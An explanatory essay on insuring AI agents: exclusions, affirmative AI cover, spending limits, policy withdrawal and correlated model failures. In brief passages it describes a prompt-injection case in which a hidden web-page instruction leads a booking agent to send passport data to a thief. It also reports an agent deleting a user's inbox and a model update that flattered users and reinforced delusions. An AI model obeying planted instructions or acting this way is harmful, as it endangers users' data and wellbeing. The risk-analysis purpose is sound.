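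The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what that includes. If the furniture maker's designer asks a chatbot how strong a joint needs to be, and the chair later collapses under a guest, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. The exclusions also define generative AI loosely, to include any system trained on data that can create "content or responses". Lyons describes an AI camera system that passes a whole run of defective goods on a production line. An insurer might argue that "pass" is a response, though few people would call that system generative.

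W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has proposed much broader wording. According to CSIS, it excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products and services that incorporate it. It covers more than generative AI, so even a spam filter could count. Because an alleged use is enough, the insurer could refuse a claim even if a human employee wrote the bedbug story and the hotel's lawyers wrongly blamed the agent.

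CSIS also illustrates the insurers' retreat with Aon's 2023 comparison of 14 AI risks against eight kinds of business insurance, which marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But the comparison predates ISO's AI exclusions, and many of the 90 have nothing to do with AI. For example, a policy for employment disputes isn't meant to cover patent infringement, whether or not AI is involved. Counting the risks that no policy covers would be more useful.

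### Approved exclusions and exclusions in use

In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI losses. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed such requests in 2026, and those pursuing exclusions include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG.

These figures count permissions to exclude AI rather than policies that exclude it. AIG obtained the right to exclude generative AI but has said it has no current plans to use that right. ISO's exclusions are also optional. Even Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance*, an advertisement for a company that would gain from a rush of exclusions, says that most AI exclusions aren't in force yet. Similarly, a credit insurer's right to cancel a limit at any time is little evidence of how often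 it does so.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that the growing number of filings probably means insurers will start using the exclusions. Insurers normally change a policy's terms at its yearly renewal, so an insurer that starts adding an exclusion would take about a year to reach all its policyholders. There seems to be no public count of the policies that now contain such an exclusion.

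On July 10, 2026, ISO confirmed that it was drafting more exclusions, for agentic AI, though it doesn't seem to have published them by early December. A business can also lack cover when its policy has no AI exclusion. According to CSIS, corporate security chiefs are being advised to check how their cyber and technology policies define a "user". If it means only an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

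### What can a deployer buy instead?

Several companies now sell affirmative cover. The descriptions of aiSure, Armilla and HSB below come mainly from Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* and HSB's product page. Testudo's terms come from FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m* and American Banker's *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*. The limit for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) comes from CSIS.

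| Product | What leads to a payment | Highest limit | What the insurer examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | A system performs worse than agreed (some versions cover lawsuits) | €15 million through the insurer Mosaic | How the developer builds and updates the model, and how it has performed |
| Armilla | Someone makes a claim, or a regulator investigates, after a system underperforms | $25 million per policyholder and $5 million per model | Each AI system |
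| AIUC | Probably failures such as false output and data leaks | $50 million per policyholder | Probably the results of its own standard, AIUC-1 |
| Testudo | Someone makes a claim over generative AI output | $9.25 million per policyholder | The business from outside, and past AI lawsuits |
| HSB | Someone makes a claim for injury, property damage or advertising injury | Not advertised | Not advertised |

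The entries for AIUC are partly guesswork because Trout and colleagues don't name the insurer whose policies they describe. They say the policies cover false output, leaks, intellectual property claims and damage to reputation, with limits of up to $50 million.

Armilla and Testudo write policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. QBE, one of Testudo's backers, also sells trade credit insurance, so at least one insurer has experience of both AI and trade credit cover, though probably in different departments.

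Armilla, Testudo and HSB pay mainly when someone else makes a claim against the policyholder. If the agent deletes the travel company's own booking records, aiSure is the only one of the five that clearly offers cover for the loss, and only if the deletion counts as a failure to perform as agreed. The market has therefore concentrated on liability to others, where the comparison with trade credit is weakest.

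The sellers of AI insurance list what they cover on their product pages but not what they exclude, while QBE and Atradius publish whole credit insurance contracts. One known gap is in AXA XL's 2024 addition to cyber policies. According to CSIS, it covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. That leaves out the travel company and most other deployers. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that begin with a failure at the model provider.

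HSB designed its cover to fill the gap left by the ISO exclusions. According to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*, HSB doesn't sell it directly, and other insurers will add it to their policies once regulators approve. A small business could therefore lose silent cover for AI and then pay to get it back. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re, which owns HSB, has predicted this "repurchase demand".

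A buyer should check whether its ordinary liability policy already covers the harm. HSB gives the example of an AI cleaning robot that runs into a customer. If the robot only steers itself around the shop, it may not count as generative AI, so the ordinary policy may still cover the injury.

Other insurers have added AI cover to existing policies or asked more questions about AI. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its products in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters ask how applicants govern their AI systems. Chubb, one of the insurers pursuing exclusions, advises businesses to document who is responsible for AI and tighten their supplier contracts before their policies come up for renewal.

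### Why an accuracy threshold resembles a due date

aiSure is the product on sale that most resembles insurance against an unpaid invoice. Suppose a software company sells the travel company a system for sorting refund requests, and guarantees that it will sort at least 95 percent correctly. Each month someone checks a random sample of 400 requests. One month the system gets only 372 (93 percent) right. It handled 40,000 requests that month, so it made about 800 more mistakes than the guarantee allowed. If each mistake costs €50, the software company owes €40,000, and aiSure covers the payment.

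The two companies agreed in advance what counts as failure and how to measure it, much as a seller and a buyer agree on a sum and a due date. The travel company doesn't have to sue or show that anybody was careless to be paid. Munich Re says its AI cover does not require a finding of legal liability.

In this example the software company buys the insurance, as if the hotel chain had insured its own debts. But aiSure also has a version for businesses that use AI, including systems bought from others. The travel company would then hold the policy and be paid when another company's product failed, which is very close to the furniture maker's position.

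Munich Re's assessment also resembles a credit grade. Munich Re examines how the developer trains, updates and monitors the model, then uses past performance to estimate the chance that the model will miss the threshold. That chance depends heavily on where the two sides set the threshold. If the refund system's true accuracy is 97 percent, random variation in the sample will put its score below a 95 percent threshold in about one month out of 100. With a 97 percent threshold, the same system would fall short in about 42 months out of 100.

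Somebody still has to check which of the refund system's answers were right. This is easiest for tasks with a clear outcome, such as finding faulty cars at the end of a production line, which is one of Munich Re's examples.

The threshold also measures how often a system fails, not how much harm each failure does. An agent could answer 99.9 percent of questions correctly and still falsely claim in public that a hotel has bedbugs. Munich Re describes this kind of insurance as suited to frequent, small losses. The closest match to trade credit insurance therefore mainly covers losses that a big deployer could budget for itself, although a sudden fall in accuracy across thousands of decisions could still be expensive.

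Armilla combines the two approaches. In one of its examples, a procurement company's AI agent misses an agreed accuracy target for placing orders and sends orders to the wrong suppliers. The policy covers the clients' claims for their extra costs. The target helps establish that the system failed, but someone still has to make a claim.

### What the AIUC-1 standard checks

AIUC released its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. It covers security, safety and reliability at businesses that deploy agents, but not the model providers' controls. To address false statements, for example, AIUC-1 prescribes filters that check whether a source supports an answer, and citations so users can check for themselves. The agent must also reach set scores in performance evaluations, which testers repeat quarterly. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes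 a separate audit of the deploying company's policies and operations.

Of the four standards and frameworks that Trout and colleagues compare, only AIUC-1 requires agents to reach set scores. The American government's voluntary framework recommends testing for false output, and ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (not the insurance body called ISO), doesn't mention the problem by name. An insurer can use scores to set prices, but it learns much less about how often an agent fails from a certificate for good management. However, frequent revisions to a standard burden companies and make this year's scores harder to compare with last year's.

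AIUC sells both the standard and the insurance, and three of the report's authors, including Trout, work for it. They disclose this and say they judged all four by the same criteria. AIUC also accredits the auditors, so no outside body vouches for the system as a whole.

Selling both certificates and insurance isn't necessarily bad. Credit insurers also grade the companies they cover, and they lose money if their grades are too generous. AIUC has the same reason to be strict if it bears a good part of the claims itself and most certified companies buy its insurance. Otherwise it earns money from certificates without paying when the agents it approves fail.

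### How the demands compare

| | Credit insurers | Insurers of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before cover | Accounts and payment records of each large buyer | Tests and reviews of AI systems, or past lawsuits |
| What the policy has to include | Usually all of the seller's customers | Armilla reviews and prices systems one by one |
| Activity to declare | All sales | Usually revenue or size |
| Early warnings | Overdue invoices, within 14 days at QBE and 30 at Atradius | None advertised |
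| Checks during the policy | Monitoring of buyers and audits of the seller | Quarterly tests under AIUC-1 |
| The policyholder's own share | Usually 10 to 20 percent of each loss | A deductible at Armilla |
| Proof of a claim | Invoice and proof of delivery | Measured performance for aiSure, a claim or investigation for most others |

Insurers of AI demand at least as much as credit insurers do before agreeing to coverage. According to Armilla (2026), every policy includes an independent certification of the AI system, and the company has drawn on more than 500 evaluations. Credit insurers rarely examine a single buyer this closely.

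AI insurers seem to ask for less afterwards. If the travel company can choose which systems to insure, it has a reason to pick the ones it worries about. To prevent this, credit insurers require sellers to declare all their sales. A duty to report failures before anyone claims would help an insurer even more, because it could warn other policyholders that run similar agents.

Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters also ask whether an agent deals with customers, whether it carries out actions or only recommends them, and who in the business is responsible for it. They describe a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes.

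The booking agent has all three, since it reads hotels' web pages, sees customers' records and issues refunds. A hidden instruction on a web page could make it send a customer's passport details to a thief. The travel company can block that route by having a separate system read the web pages and pass on only prices and dates. An insurer can check this by looking at the agent's permissions, without waiting for claims data.

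### Do such demands reduce losses?

The best evidence comes from cyber insurance, and it is mixed. In a 2025 study summarized by CSIS, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff conclude that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of insisting on good security. The insurers made shallow demands and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped to pay for more attacks.

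Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They divide the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups into quartiles by loss ratio, using regulators' data for 2018 to 2024. By their account, the best quartile's loss ratios were consistently more than 20 percent below the market's. When ransomware attacks surged in 2020, the gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. They take this as a sign that careful underwriting and help with security led to fewer and smaller claims.

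The best quarter of insurers is chosen by loss ratio, so it is bound to beat the market. Suppose all 20 insurers were equally good and their loss ratios varied only by luck, with a standard deviation of 20 points. On average, the best five would still beat the worst five by about 49 points, nearly as much as the real gap in 2019. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, but the loss ratios would be stronger evidence of skill if the same insurers came out ahead year after year. The gap could also widen in a bad year because losses are larger and hit some insurers harder than others.

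Customer selection could produce the same pattern even without luck. For example, two insurers might each cover 50 careful businesses that each lose $3,000 a year on average and 50 careless ones that each lose $7,000. If every business pays a $10,000 premium, both insurers have a loss ratio of 50 percent. If the first insurer then demands proof of good security, the careless businesses can't provide it and move to the second insurer, while the careful ones all join the first.

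The first insurer's loss ratio is now 30 percent and the second's is 70 percent. Total losses are still $1 million, because no business has become safer. If the careless businesses had improved their security to keep their cover, total losses would have fallen to $600,000. The first insurer would have had a loss ratio of 30 percent either way, so it can't tell from its own figures which happened.

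Higher prices also reduce a loss ratio. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain the differences, and attribute the rest to risk selection, required security controls and advice, without separating their effects. All three benefit the insurer, but selection alone only moves losses to other insurers or uninsured businesses.

They also cite a German survey in which insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy. Comparing growth removes any difference that stayed constant, such as insured businesses having better security from the start. But insured businesses may also have been quicker to improve, or insurers may have dropped the worst of them.

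The strongest evidence that insurers' demands can prevent harm comes from medicine. Rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s led insurers and American anesthesiologists to study old claims together and draw up safer practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15 to 25 percent less in premiums. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers can't have achieved this by choosing better doctors, because the figures cover patients in general, not one insurer's customers. But medical equipment and training may also have improved over those 20 years, so it is uncertain how much of the decline insurers caused.

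Schwarcz and Wolff may be right about most cyber insurers even if the best ones made their customers safer. Competition may explain the difference, because an insurer that insists on strong security loses customers to one that doesn't, at least until losses rise. Trout and colleagues think that if reinsurers and regulators had pressed cyber insurers, the insurers could have made businesses adopt multi-factor authentication (a second check at login) well before the ransomware surge. Insurers of AI face the same temptation to demand less of customers now, as they compete for their first ones.

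Criminals may prefer victims whose cyber insurers will pay a ransom. This problem should matter less for AI insurance, because criminals don't profit from an agent's mistakes, such as misstating a refund policy. The exception is fraud against the agent, such as a hidden instruction to send money.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of losses with and without AIUC-1 certification, and a simple one would mislead because companies with good agents are more likely to seek a certificate. An insurer could learn more by imposing a new requirement on a random half of its policyholders. Suppose it has 400 policyholders, a tenth of them normally claim each year, and the requirement halves that rate. The insurer would expect 10 claims from the half subject to the requirement and 20 from the other half. If the requirement had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in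 its favor about 6 percent of the time, so the insurer would want a second year of data. It could find out sooner by also counting the agents' failures, but only if policyholders had to report them.

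## Could insurers limit and withdraw AI cover as they do credit cover?

A credit insurer caps its cover on the hotel chain and can cancel it for future deliveries. An insurer could do much the same for an AI agent that spends money. The design below illustrates how, though no insurer seems to sell it in this form.

### A limit on unchecked transactions

The American travel company lets its AI agent book and pay for hotel rooms. Its policy allows the agent to commit at most $10,000 in one transaction and to have at most $200,000 of unchecked transactions at once. An employee checks a booking by confirming with the hotel that it exists and matches the customer's order. A transaction stops counting toward the $200,000 once the employee confirms it or the company reverses it and gets its money back. Paid invoices free up room under a credit limit in the same way.

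If the agent makes 100 bookings a day at an average of $500, it commits $50,000 a day and reaches the limit after four days without checks. The software then refuses further bookings. A credit limit is less strict, because the furniture maker can still deliver more chairs at its own risk.

In the worst case, every unchecked booking is wrong and the company recovers nothing. With an insured percentage of 90%, the insurer pays

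$200,000 × 90% = $180,000

and the travel company bears the other $20,000. This maximum doesn't depend on how often the agent fails, so the insurer knows the most it can lose at once even if it has no idea of the failure rate.

The $10,000 limit doesn't lower the maximum, but the agent has to make at least 20 mistakes to reach it, which gives the company more chances to notice. For larger purchases the agent can ask a person. According to Zhu, OpenAI introduced confirmation controls for agents' real-world actions in July 2025.

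The policy has to treat confirmed mistakes differently from good bookings. If a mistake stopped counting against the limit as soon as someone found it, the agent could lose another $200,000 in the next four days. At that pace the insurer would pay about $16.4 million a year. A mistake that the company can't reverse should therefore keep counting against the limit until the insurer restores the limit, just as a bankrupt buyer doesn't get a new credit limit.

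An employee can also mistakenly approve a booking at a hotel that doesn't exist, and the loss then appears weeks after the booking has stopped counting toward the limit. If the insurer covers such losses, it could owe more than its $180,000 maximum. Ending cover once a booking is checked keeps that maximum and gives the company a reason to check properly. But checking 100 bookings a day at three minutes each takes an employee five hours, and if a check takes as long as making the booking by hand, the company might as well not use the agent.

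### Harms that a spending limit doesn't reach

Armilla's policy, as FF News describes it, covers defamation, leaks of private data and damage to other people's property, among other things. An agent can cause all of these without spending a cent. With the amounts from earlier examples:

| Failure | Amount counted toward the $200,000 limit | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 400 wrong bookings at $500 each | $200,000 | $200,000 |
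| A false story that a hotel has bedbugs | $0 | $300,000 |
| A leak of every customer's passport details | $0 | $10 million |
| Wrong advice that a traveler needs no vaccination | $0 | No fixed maximum |

In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li imagines an agent that leaks its login credentials while using another company's service, and one that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. The offer commits money, but it is made by email, so a program that counts payments wouldn't detect it. Li also reports a real case in which OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's superintelligence lab.

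For data leaks, an insurer could limit how many records an agent can open instead of how much it can spend. If the travel company has 70,000 customers and each leaked record costs it $150, leaking every record would cost $10.5 million. An agent that can open only 200 records a day can leak at most $30,000 worth daily. The limit helps only if the company notices the leak quickly.

Nothing similar works for injury and defamation. The travel company could limit the number of conversations that nobody has reviewed, but a single sentence can cost a hotel $300,000 or put a traveler in the hospital. For these harms, the insurer has to rely on an ordinary policy limit.

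### What the insurer would have to see

To apply the transaction limit, the insurer needs to know the number and value of the agent's transactions and which of them are still unchecked. It also needs to know which model the agent runs on and whether its safeguards are on, because either can change while the number of bookings stays the same.

An overdue check is the closest equivalent to an overdue invoice. If the policy allows two days for a check, the company reports any booking still unchecked on the third day. A growing backlog is a warning even when every booking turns out to be right, because it suggests the company can no longer check bookings as fast as its agent makes them.

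Only the travel company knows whether the hotel confirmed a booking, but the model provider already holds much of the other information. Trout and colleagues propose that model providers and cloud companies share it with insurers. Their list includes:

- the model version, and whether the provider's content filter is on
- how often the provider blocks the customer's requests
- which tools the agent uses, in what order, and how often it takes high-impact actions such as payments
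- whether the agent stops for human approval where it should
- how the deployer structures the agent's standing instructions
- anonymized totals showing what kinds of answers the agent gives

The last item could reveal that a customer service agent has started giving financial advice. Trout and colleagues compare the arrangement to the devices that record how commercial vehicles are driven, which insurers already use to set premiums.

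A vehicle's device records the policyholder's own driving, though, while an agent's logs contain other people's passport numbers and medical needs. Collecting only counts and settings avoids most of this privacy problem, but sorting the agent's answers into categories requires a person or another model to read them first.

Commercial secrecy is a separate worry, because the same insurer may also cover the travel company's competitors. The agent's instructions may contain the company's pricing rules, and the company's booking volumes show how well the business is doing. An insurer could reasonably ask every company for the model version, the filter setting and the number of payments, and offer a discount to those that share more.

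The providers' conflict of interest is harder to deal with. A provider earns money when its customers use more of its model, and it doesn't want a reputation for failures. If policies exclude losses that begin with the model, as Trout and colleagues recommend, the provider's records may decide whether its own model was to blame. A credit insurer would be in the same position if it learned about the hotel chain's payments only from the hotel chain. (The people who worked on the proposal include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.)

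The travel company can keep its own logs for the insurer to compare with the provider's records. The company also has an interest in the outcome, but it would have trouble making false logs match the provider's counts. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organizations to verify companies' AI controls, which would give insurers a source with less at stake.

### Who watches agents live?

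Harbor, a San Francisco company that announced $10 million in funding in October 2026, offers the closest existing product to this kind of monitoring. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges from Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), Harbor finds every agent a company runs and measures its risk. It checks each agent's decisions against the company's own rules and blocks those that break them. It measures the risk again whenever the agent's model, tools or data change, and insures the risk that remains.

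Mount, a startup backed by Y Combinator, describes a similar combination of scanning, attack tests, repairs and insurance, but doesn't mention blocking individual decisions. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence, Testudo's "active liability monitoring" scans American lawsuits to see where claims are coming from. It therefore wouldn't detect that the travel company had switched off a filter.

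Harbor argues that an insurer that pays for losses has good reason to make its controls work. It also has a reason to make them too strict. Suppose a $500 booking earns the travel company $50 and has a 2 percent chance of being a total loss. Blocking it saves the insurer an average of $9 in claims and costs the travel company an average of $48 in profit. Credit insurers that cancel cover on worthwhile sales make the same kind of mistake. Harbor reduces this danger by enforcing the customer's rules, provided the customer actually writes them.

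Harbor is also very new. No public evidence yet shows whether its customers lose less than others do. Its $10 million in startup funding would cover little of the loss from a single leak of passport details, so it would need other insurers or reinsurers to help cover large losses.

### What happens after the insurer withdraws?

If the insurer withdraws cover for new bookings on a Monday and the company checks existing ones within two days, the insured exposure ends by Wednesday. That is faster than in trade credit, where the furniture maker's customers take 60 days to pay.

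Liability claims take far longer. A customer who falls ill after bad advice may not sue for two years. Whether the travel company's old policy still applies then depends on which of two kinds of liability policy it bought. An occurrence policy covers injury or damage that happens while the policy is in force, however late the claim arrives. A claims-made policy covers only claims made during the policy period.

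Suppose the insurer withdraws all cover on September 30, 2027:

| What happens | Occurrence policy | Claims-made policy |
|---|---|---|
| A customer falls ill in June 2027 and claims in August | Covered | Covered |
| A customer falls ill in June 2027 and claims in March 2029 | Covered | Not covered |
| The agent gives wrong advice in September 2027, and the customer falls ill in November | Not covered | Not covered |
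| The agent gives wrong advice in October 2027 | Not covered | Not covered |

Withdrawing an occurrence policy works much like canceling a credit limit, because the insurer still covers harm that has already happened. Withdrawing a claims-made policy is much harsher, because it can end cover for past harm that hasn't yet led to a claim. It is as if Atradius could stop covering the chairs delivered in January because the hotel chain hadn't yet missed a payment.

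A new insurer may not fill the gap. Claims-made policies often have a retroactive date, and New York Codes, Rules and Regulations require a notice on such policies stating that incidents before that date aren't covered. If the travel company's next policy has a retroactive date of October 1, 2027, neither the old policy nor the new one covers a 2029 claim from the customer who fell ill in June.

The usual remedy is an extended reporting period, or "tail", during which the old insurer still accepts claims. Many policies include 30 to 60 days automatically, and policyholders can often buy a year or more, according to Progressive Commercial's *What is extended reporting period insurance?* New York's rules, which Justia reproduces, require 60 days for most claims-made policies. If claims arrive evenly over the three years after a mistake, a 60-day tail covers only about one in 18 claims from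 mistakes made just before the insurer withdraws.

According to PropertyCasualty360's *Claims-made vs. Occurrence coverages* (2023), a tail covers only events that happened while the policy was in force, so it doesn't cover new mistakes. Whether it would cover the customer who received bad advice in September and fell ill in November depends on whether the policy treats the mistake or the illness as the event.

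The right to buy a tail may not apply when insurers offer to renew on much worse terms. In *Segal Co. v Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's, London* (Ellerin, 2005), insurers had paid a consulting firm more than $21 million in claims over a period in which it paid $1.52 million in premiums. They offered to renew its main policy but raised the premium from $218,500 a year to $3.25 million and the deductible from $250,000 to $7.5 million per claim. The firm regarded this as a refusal to renew and asked to buy a tail. But the policy stated that quoting a different premium or deductible was not a refusal, and a New York appeals court held that the firm had no right to the tail.

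New York normally requires insurers to offer one. The requirement didn't apply here because the firm had bought its policies through a surplus lines broker, a specialist who places business with insurers that have no license in the state. A second exception, for large companies, would also have exempted the policies. Armilla offers its AI cover only through surplus lines brokers, so a New York travel company that buys it should probably rely on the contract's terms rather than the state's minimum standards.

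Insurers have good reasons to prefer claims-made cover for AI. An occurrence policy sold in 2027 could still produce claims in the 2030s, from a model that nobody uses anymore. A fair compromise would be a claims-made policy with a tail of at least three years, with the tail's price fixed when the policy starts because the travel company has no other seller to turn to after a withdrawal. New York's regulation *Terms and conditions of medical malpractice policies other than for physicians* goes further and requires insurers to offer a tail of unlimited length, presumably because medical injuries can take years to come to light.

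### What should trigger a review?

Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during an annual policy, but only 68 percent between quarterly reviews.

The estimate is less certain than it sounds. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of the best-known measurements, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the true figure is within 10 percent of four months, a year's growth is between 6.6-fold and tenfold. But the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR, the group behind the measurements, also reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

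Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work looks very different from METR's trend. Naam finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on the trend are 33 times the task length that OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times the length that Google measured. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted.

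An insurer doesn't have to settle this argument. The risk from the travel company's agent changes when the provider replaces the model or the company gives the agent more to do, not merely because better models exist. If the company checks the agent every two hours instead of every 15 minutes, the $200,000 limit still applies to bookings, but the agent can make eight times as many statements between reviews.

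Reviews should therefore take place when the agent changes, as well as on scheduled dates. Sensible triggers would include a new model version, a new tool or permission, a disabled safeguard, a doubling of transactions, and a backlog of checks. Tools belong on the list because an insurer that tested only the model would miss malicious add-ons. In Li's account of OpenClaw, a review of the agent's add-on marketplace found 341 of them, which had compromised more than 9,000 installations.

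After a review, an insurer can raise the premium or lower the limit instead of withdrawing cover. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing with time for repairs in between, and a higher premium or non-renewal for companies that don't fix the faults. For the booking agent, the insurer could cut the limit to $50,000 after a model change, which would force the company to check each day's bookings the same day. If 3,000 bookings in a row are correct, which takes 30 days at 100 bookings a day, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.1 percent, and the insurer restores the $200,000 limit. With a new model every three months, the agent would spend a third of the year on the lower limit, so some companies would prefer to keep an old model for longer.

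### How much notice does a deployer need?

The furniture maker can stop delivering to the hotel chain and still sell chairs to its other customers, but the travel company may have no one to take over from its agent. If the agent holds 1,000 conversations a day and an employee can handle 50, the company needs 20 trained people to replace it, and it may have laid off its call center staff a year earlier.

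A company that loses its AI cover can keep its agent running without insurance, but its customers may not allow that. CSIS reports that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers that can't prove they have the relevant cover. Armilla advertises its policies to companies with deals waiting on proof of AI insurance. This is a sales pitch, but it suggests that some contracts now require such insurance.

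Other kinds of insurance show how disruptive a sudden withdrawal can be. Insurers withdrew war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz on March 5, 2026. CSIS considers this a major reason why shipowners stopped using the strait, though missiles and mines would have kept many away anyway. Trout and colleagues write that the loss of terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 11, 2001 halted big construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in.

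Credit insurers give anything from one day's to 90 days' notice, depending on the policy. There seem to be no published notice periods for AI cover. The cost of a longer one is easy to work out if the insurer has a figure for expected losses. Suppose the agent's are normally $100,000 a year and a bad update multiplies them by ten. Until the cover ends, the insurer expects to lose:

| Notice | Expected claims during the notice period |
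|---|---|
| 1 day | $2,700 |
| 30 days | $82,000 |
| 90 days | $247,000 |

If such an update has a 1 in 20 chance of happening in a year, 90 days' notice instead of one day adds about $12,000 to expected yearly claims. A company would probably pay that for the longer notice if it depends on its agent, but might not if it has a spare call center.

The notice period can vary with what the agent does. The insurer could stop covering new bookings above $1,000 with a day's notice, since an employee can approve those by hand, and keep the liability cover in place for 90 days while the company hires people or finds another insurer.

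A deployer such as the travel company can sometimes also go back to an earlier model, whereas the furniture maker can't restore the hotel chain to its earlier condition. If the policy still covers the earlier model, the insurer can withdraw cover from a faulty update almost at once without shutting down the business. This works only while the provider still offers the earlier model, so a policy that relies on switching back should require the company to test this in advance.

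## What if one AI model fails at many firms at once?

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million because of its AI system. The insurer expects 100 losses a year, or $100 million in claims. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is

$1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $10 million

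Now suppose the deployers all use the same model, which has a 1 percent chance each year of a defect that costs every one of them $1 million. Expected claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the defect occurs.

| | Independent losses | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | $10 million | $995 million |
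| Most years | $80 million to $120 million | $0 |
| Worst year in 100 | about $124 million | $10 billion |

If losses were independent, $30 million of capital on top of expected claims would be enough in all but about one year in 600. If shareholders want an extra 10 percent a year on that capital, it costs $300 per policyholder. To cover the shared defect, the insurer needs another $9.9 billion, which costs $99,000 per policyholder, though each policyholder's expected loss is $10,000. Selling more policies makes this worse, because with 20,000 deployers the bad year costs $20 billion.

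The insurer may not notice the problem for a long time. It has an 82 percent chance of going 20 years without a claim, and it could easily mistake its luck for good underwriting.

### Recessions and model defects

In the earlier trade credit example, a recession raised the default rate from 0.8 to 2.5 percent, so 97.5 percent of buyers still survived the year. Failures in a recession are also spread over months, which gives the insurer time to cut its limits.

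A model defect can reach more policyholders much faster. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model more flattering, then reversed it a week later because the model had begun, for example, to reinforce users' delusions. Trout and colleagues also describe a security flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customers' data. They consider today's accumulation risk low or manageable, but expect it to grow quickly as businesses come to depend on a few providers.

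The $10 billion year is an extreme case, because a defect harms some deployers more than others. If the travel company checks its agent's bookings, it may lose nothing. A provider can also withdraw a faulty model from all its customers at once, while nobody can stop a recession that way. But a withdrawal can itself disrupt many businesses. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum), a report from the cyber risk modeling company CyberCube, gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5. The American government forced its withdrawal in June 2026, when it had been available for three days, and it didn't return until July 1.

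Recessions raise insurers' claims while lowering the value of their investments. A big AI failure could do the same. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-related companies have accounted for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT.

### The one-factor model

The standard way to describe defaults that rise and fall together is the one-factor model. It gives each company a score for its financial strength at the end of the year:

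**strength = √ρ × *M* + √(1 − ρ) × *Z***

*M* is the state of the economy, which is the same for every company, and *Z* is the company's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation, ρ, runs from 0, where only luck matters, to 1, where only the economy does. A company defaults if its strength falls below a threshold, which is −2.33 for a company with a 1 percent chance of default. In a year when the economy is at *M*, the chance of default becomes

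**Φ[(−2.33 − √ρ × *M*) ÷ √(1 − ρ)]**

where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a number. In the worst year in 250, *M* is about −2.65. With a correlation of 0.2, the formula then gives a default rate of about 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

Applied to the 10,000 deployers, with *M* as the condition of their shared model, it gives these results:

| Correlation | Losses in the worst year in 250 | Total claims |
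|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 130 | $130 million |
| 0.05 | about 380 | $380 million |
| 0.2 | about 1,000 | $1 billion |
| 0.5 | about 2,600 | $2.6 billion |
| 0.9 | about 7,300 | $7.3 billion |
| 1 | 10,000 | $10 billion |

Expected claims are $100 million in every row, so an insurer that knows only the average loss can't tell which row it is in.

Credit insurers can estimate the correlation from how much default rates vary from year to year. If 10,000 buyers failed independently, about 0.8 to 1.2 percent would default in nearly every year, so wider swings are evidence of a common cause. International bank rules use a version of this model, with correlations of 12 to 24 percent for most loans to large companies.

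Even credit insurers know less about how defaults are correlated than about how often they occur. Thirty years of records on 10,000 buyers contain 300,000 yearly results for individual buyers, but only 30 for the economy. Insurers of AI have a few years of data and no widespread disaster to learn from. Ten years without one wouldn't help them much in estimating the risk, because a decade without a disaster would have a 90 percent chance if the yearly risk were 1 percent, and a 60 percent chance if it were 5 percent.

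A loss model based on recessions may also fit AI poorly. Recessions can be mild or severe, but a defect in an AI model may do no harm until an update or an attacker triggers it. Losses at different deployers could therefore look independent for years and then all occur in the same week.

### How many policyholders share a model?

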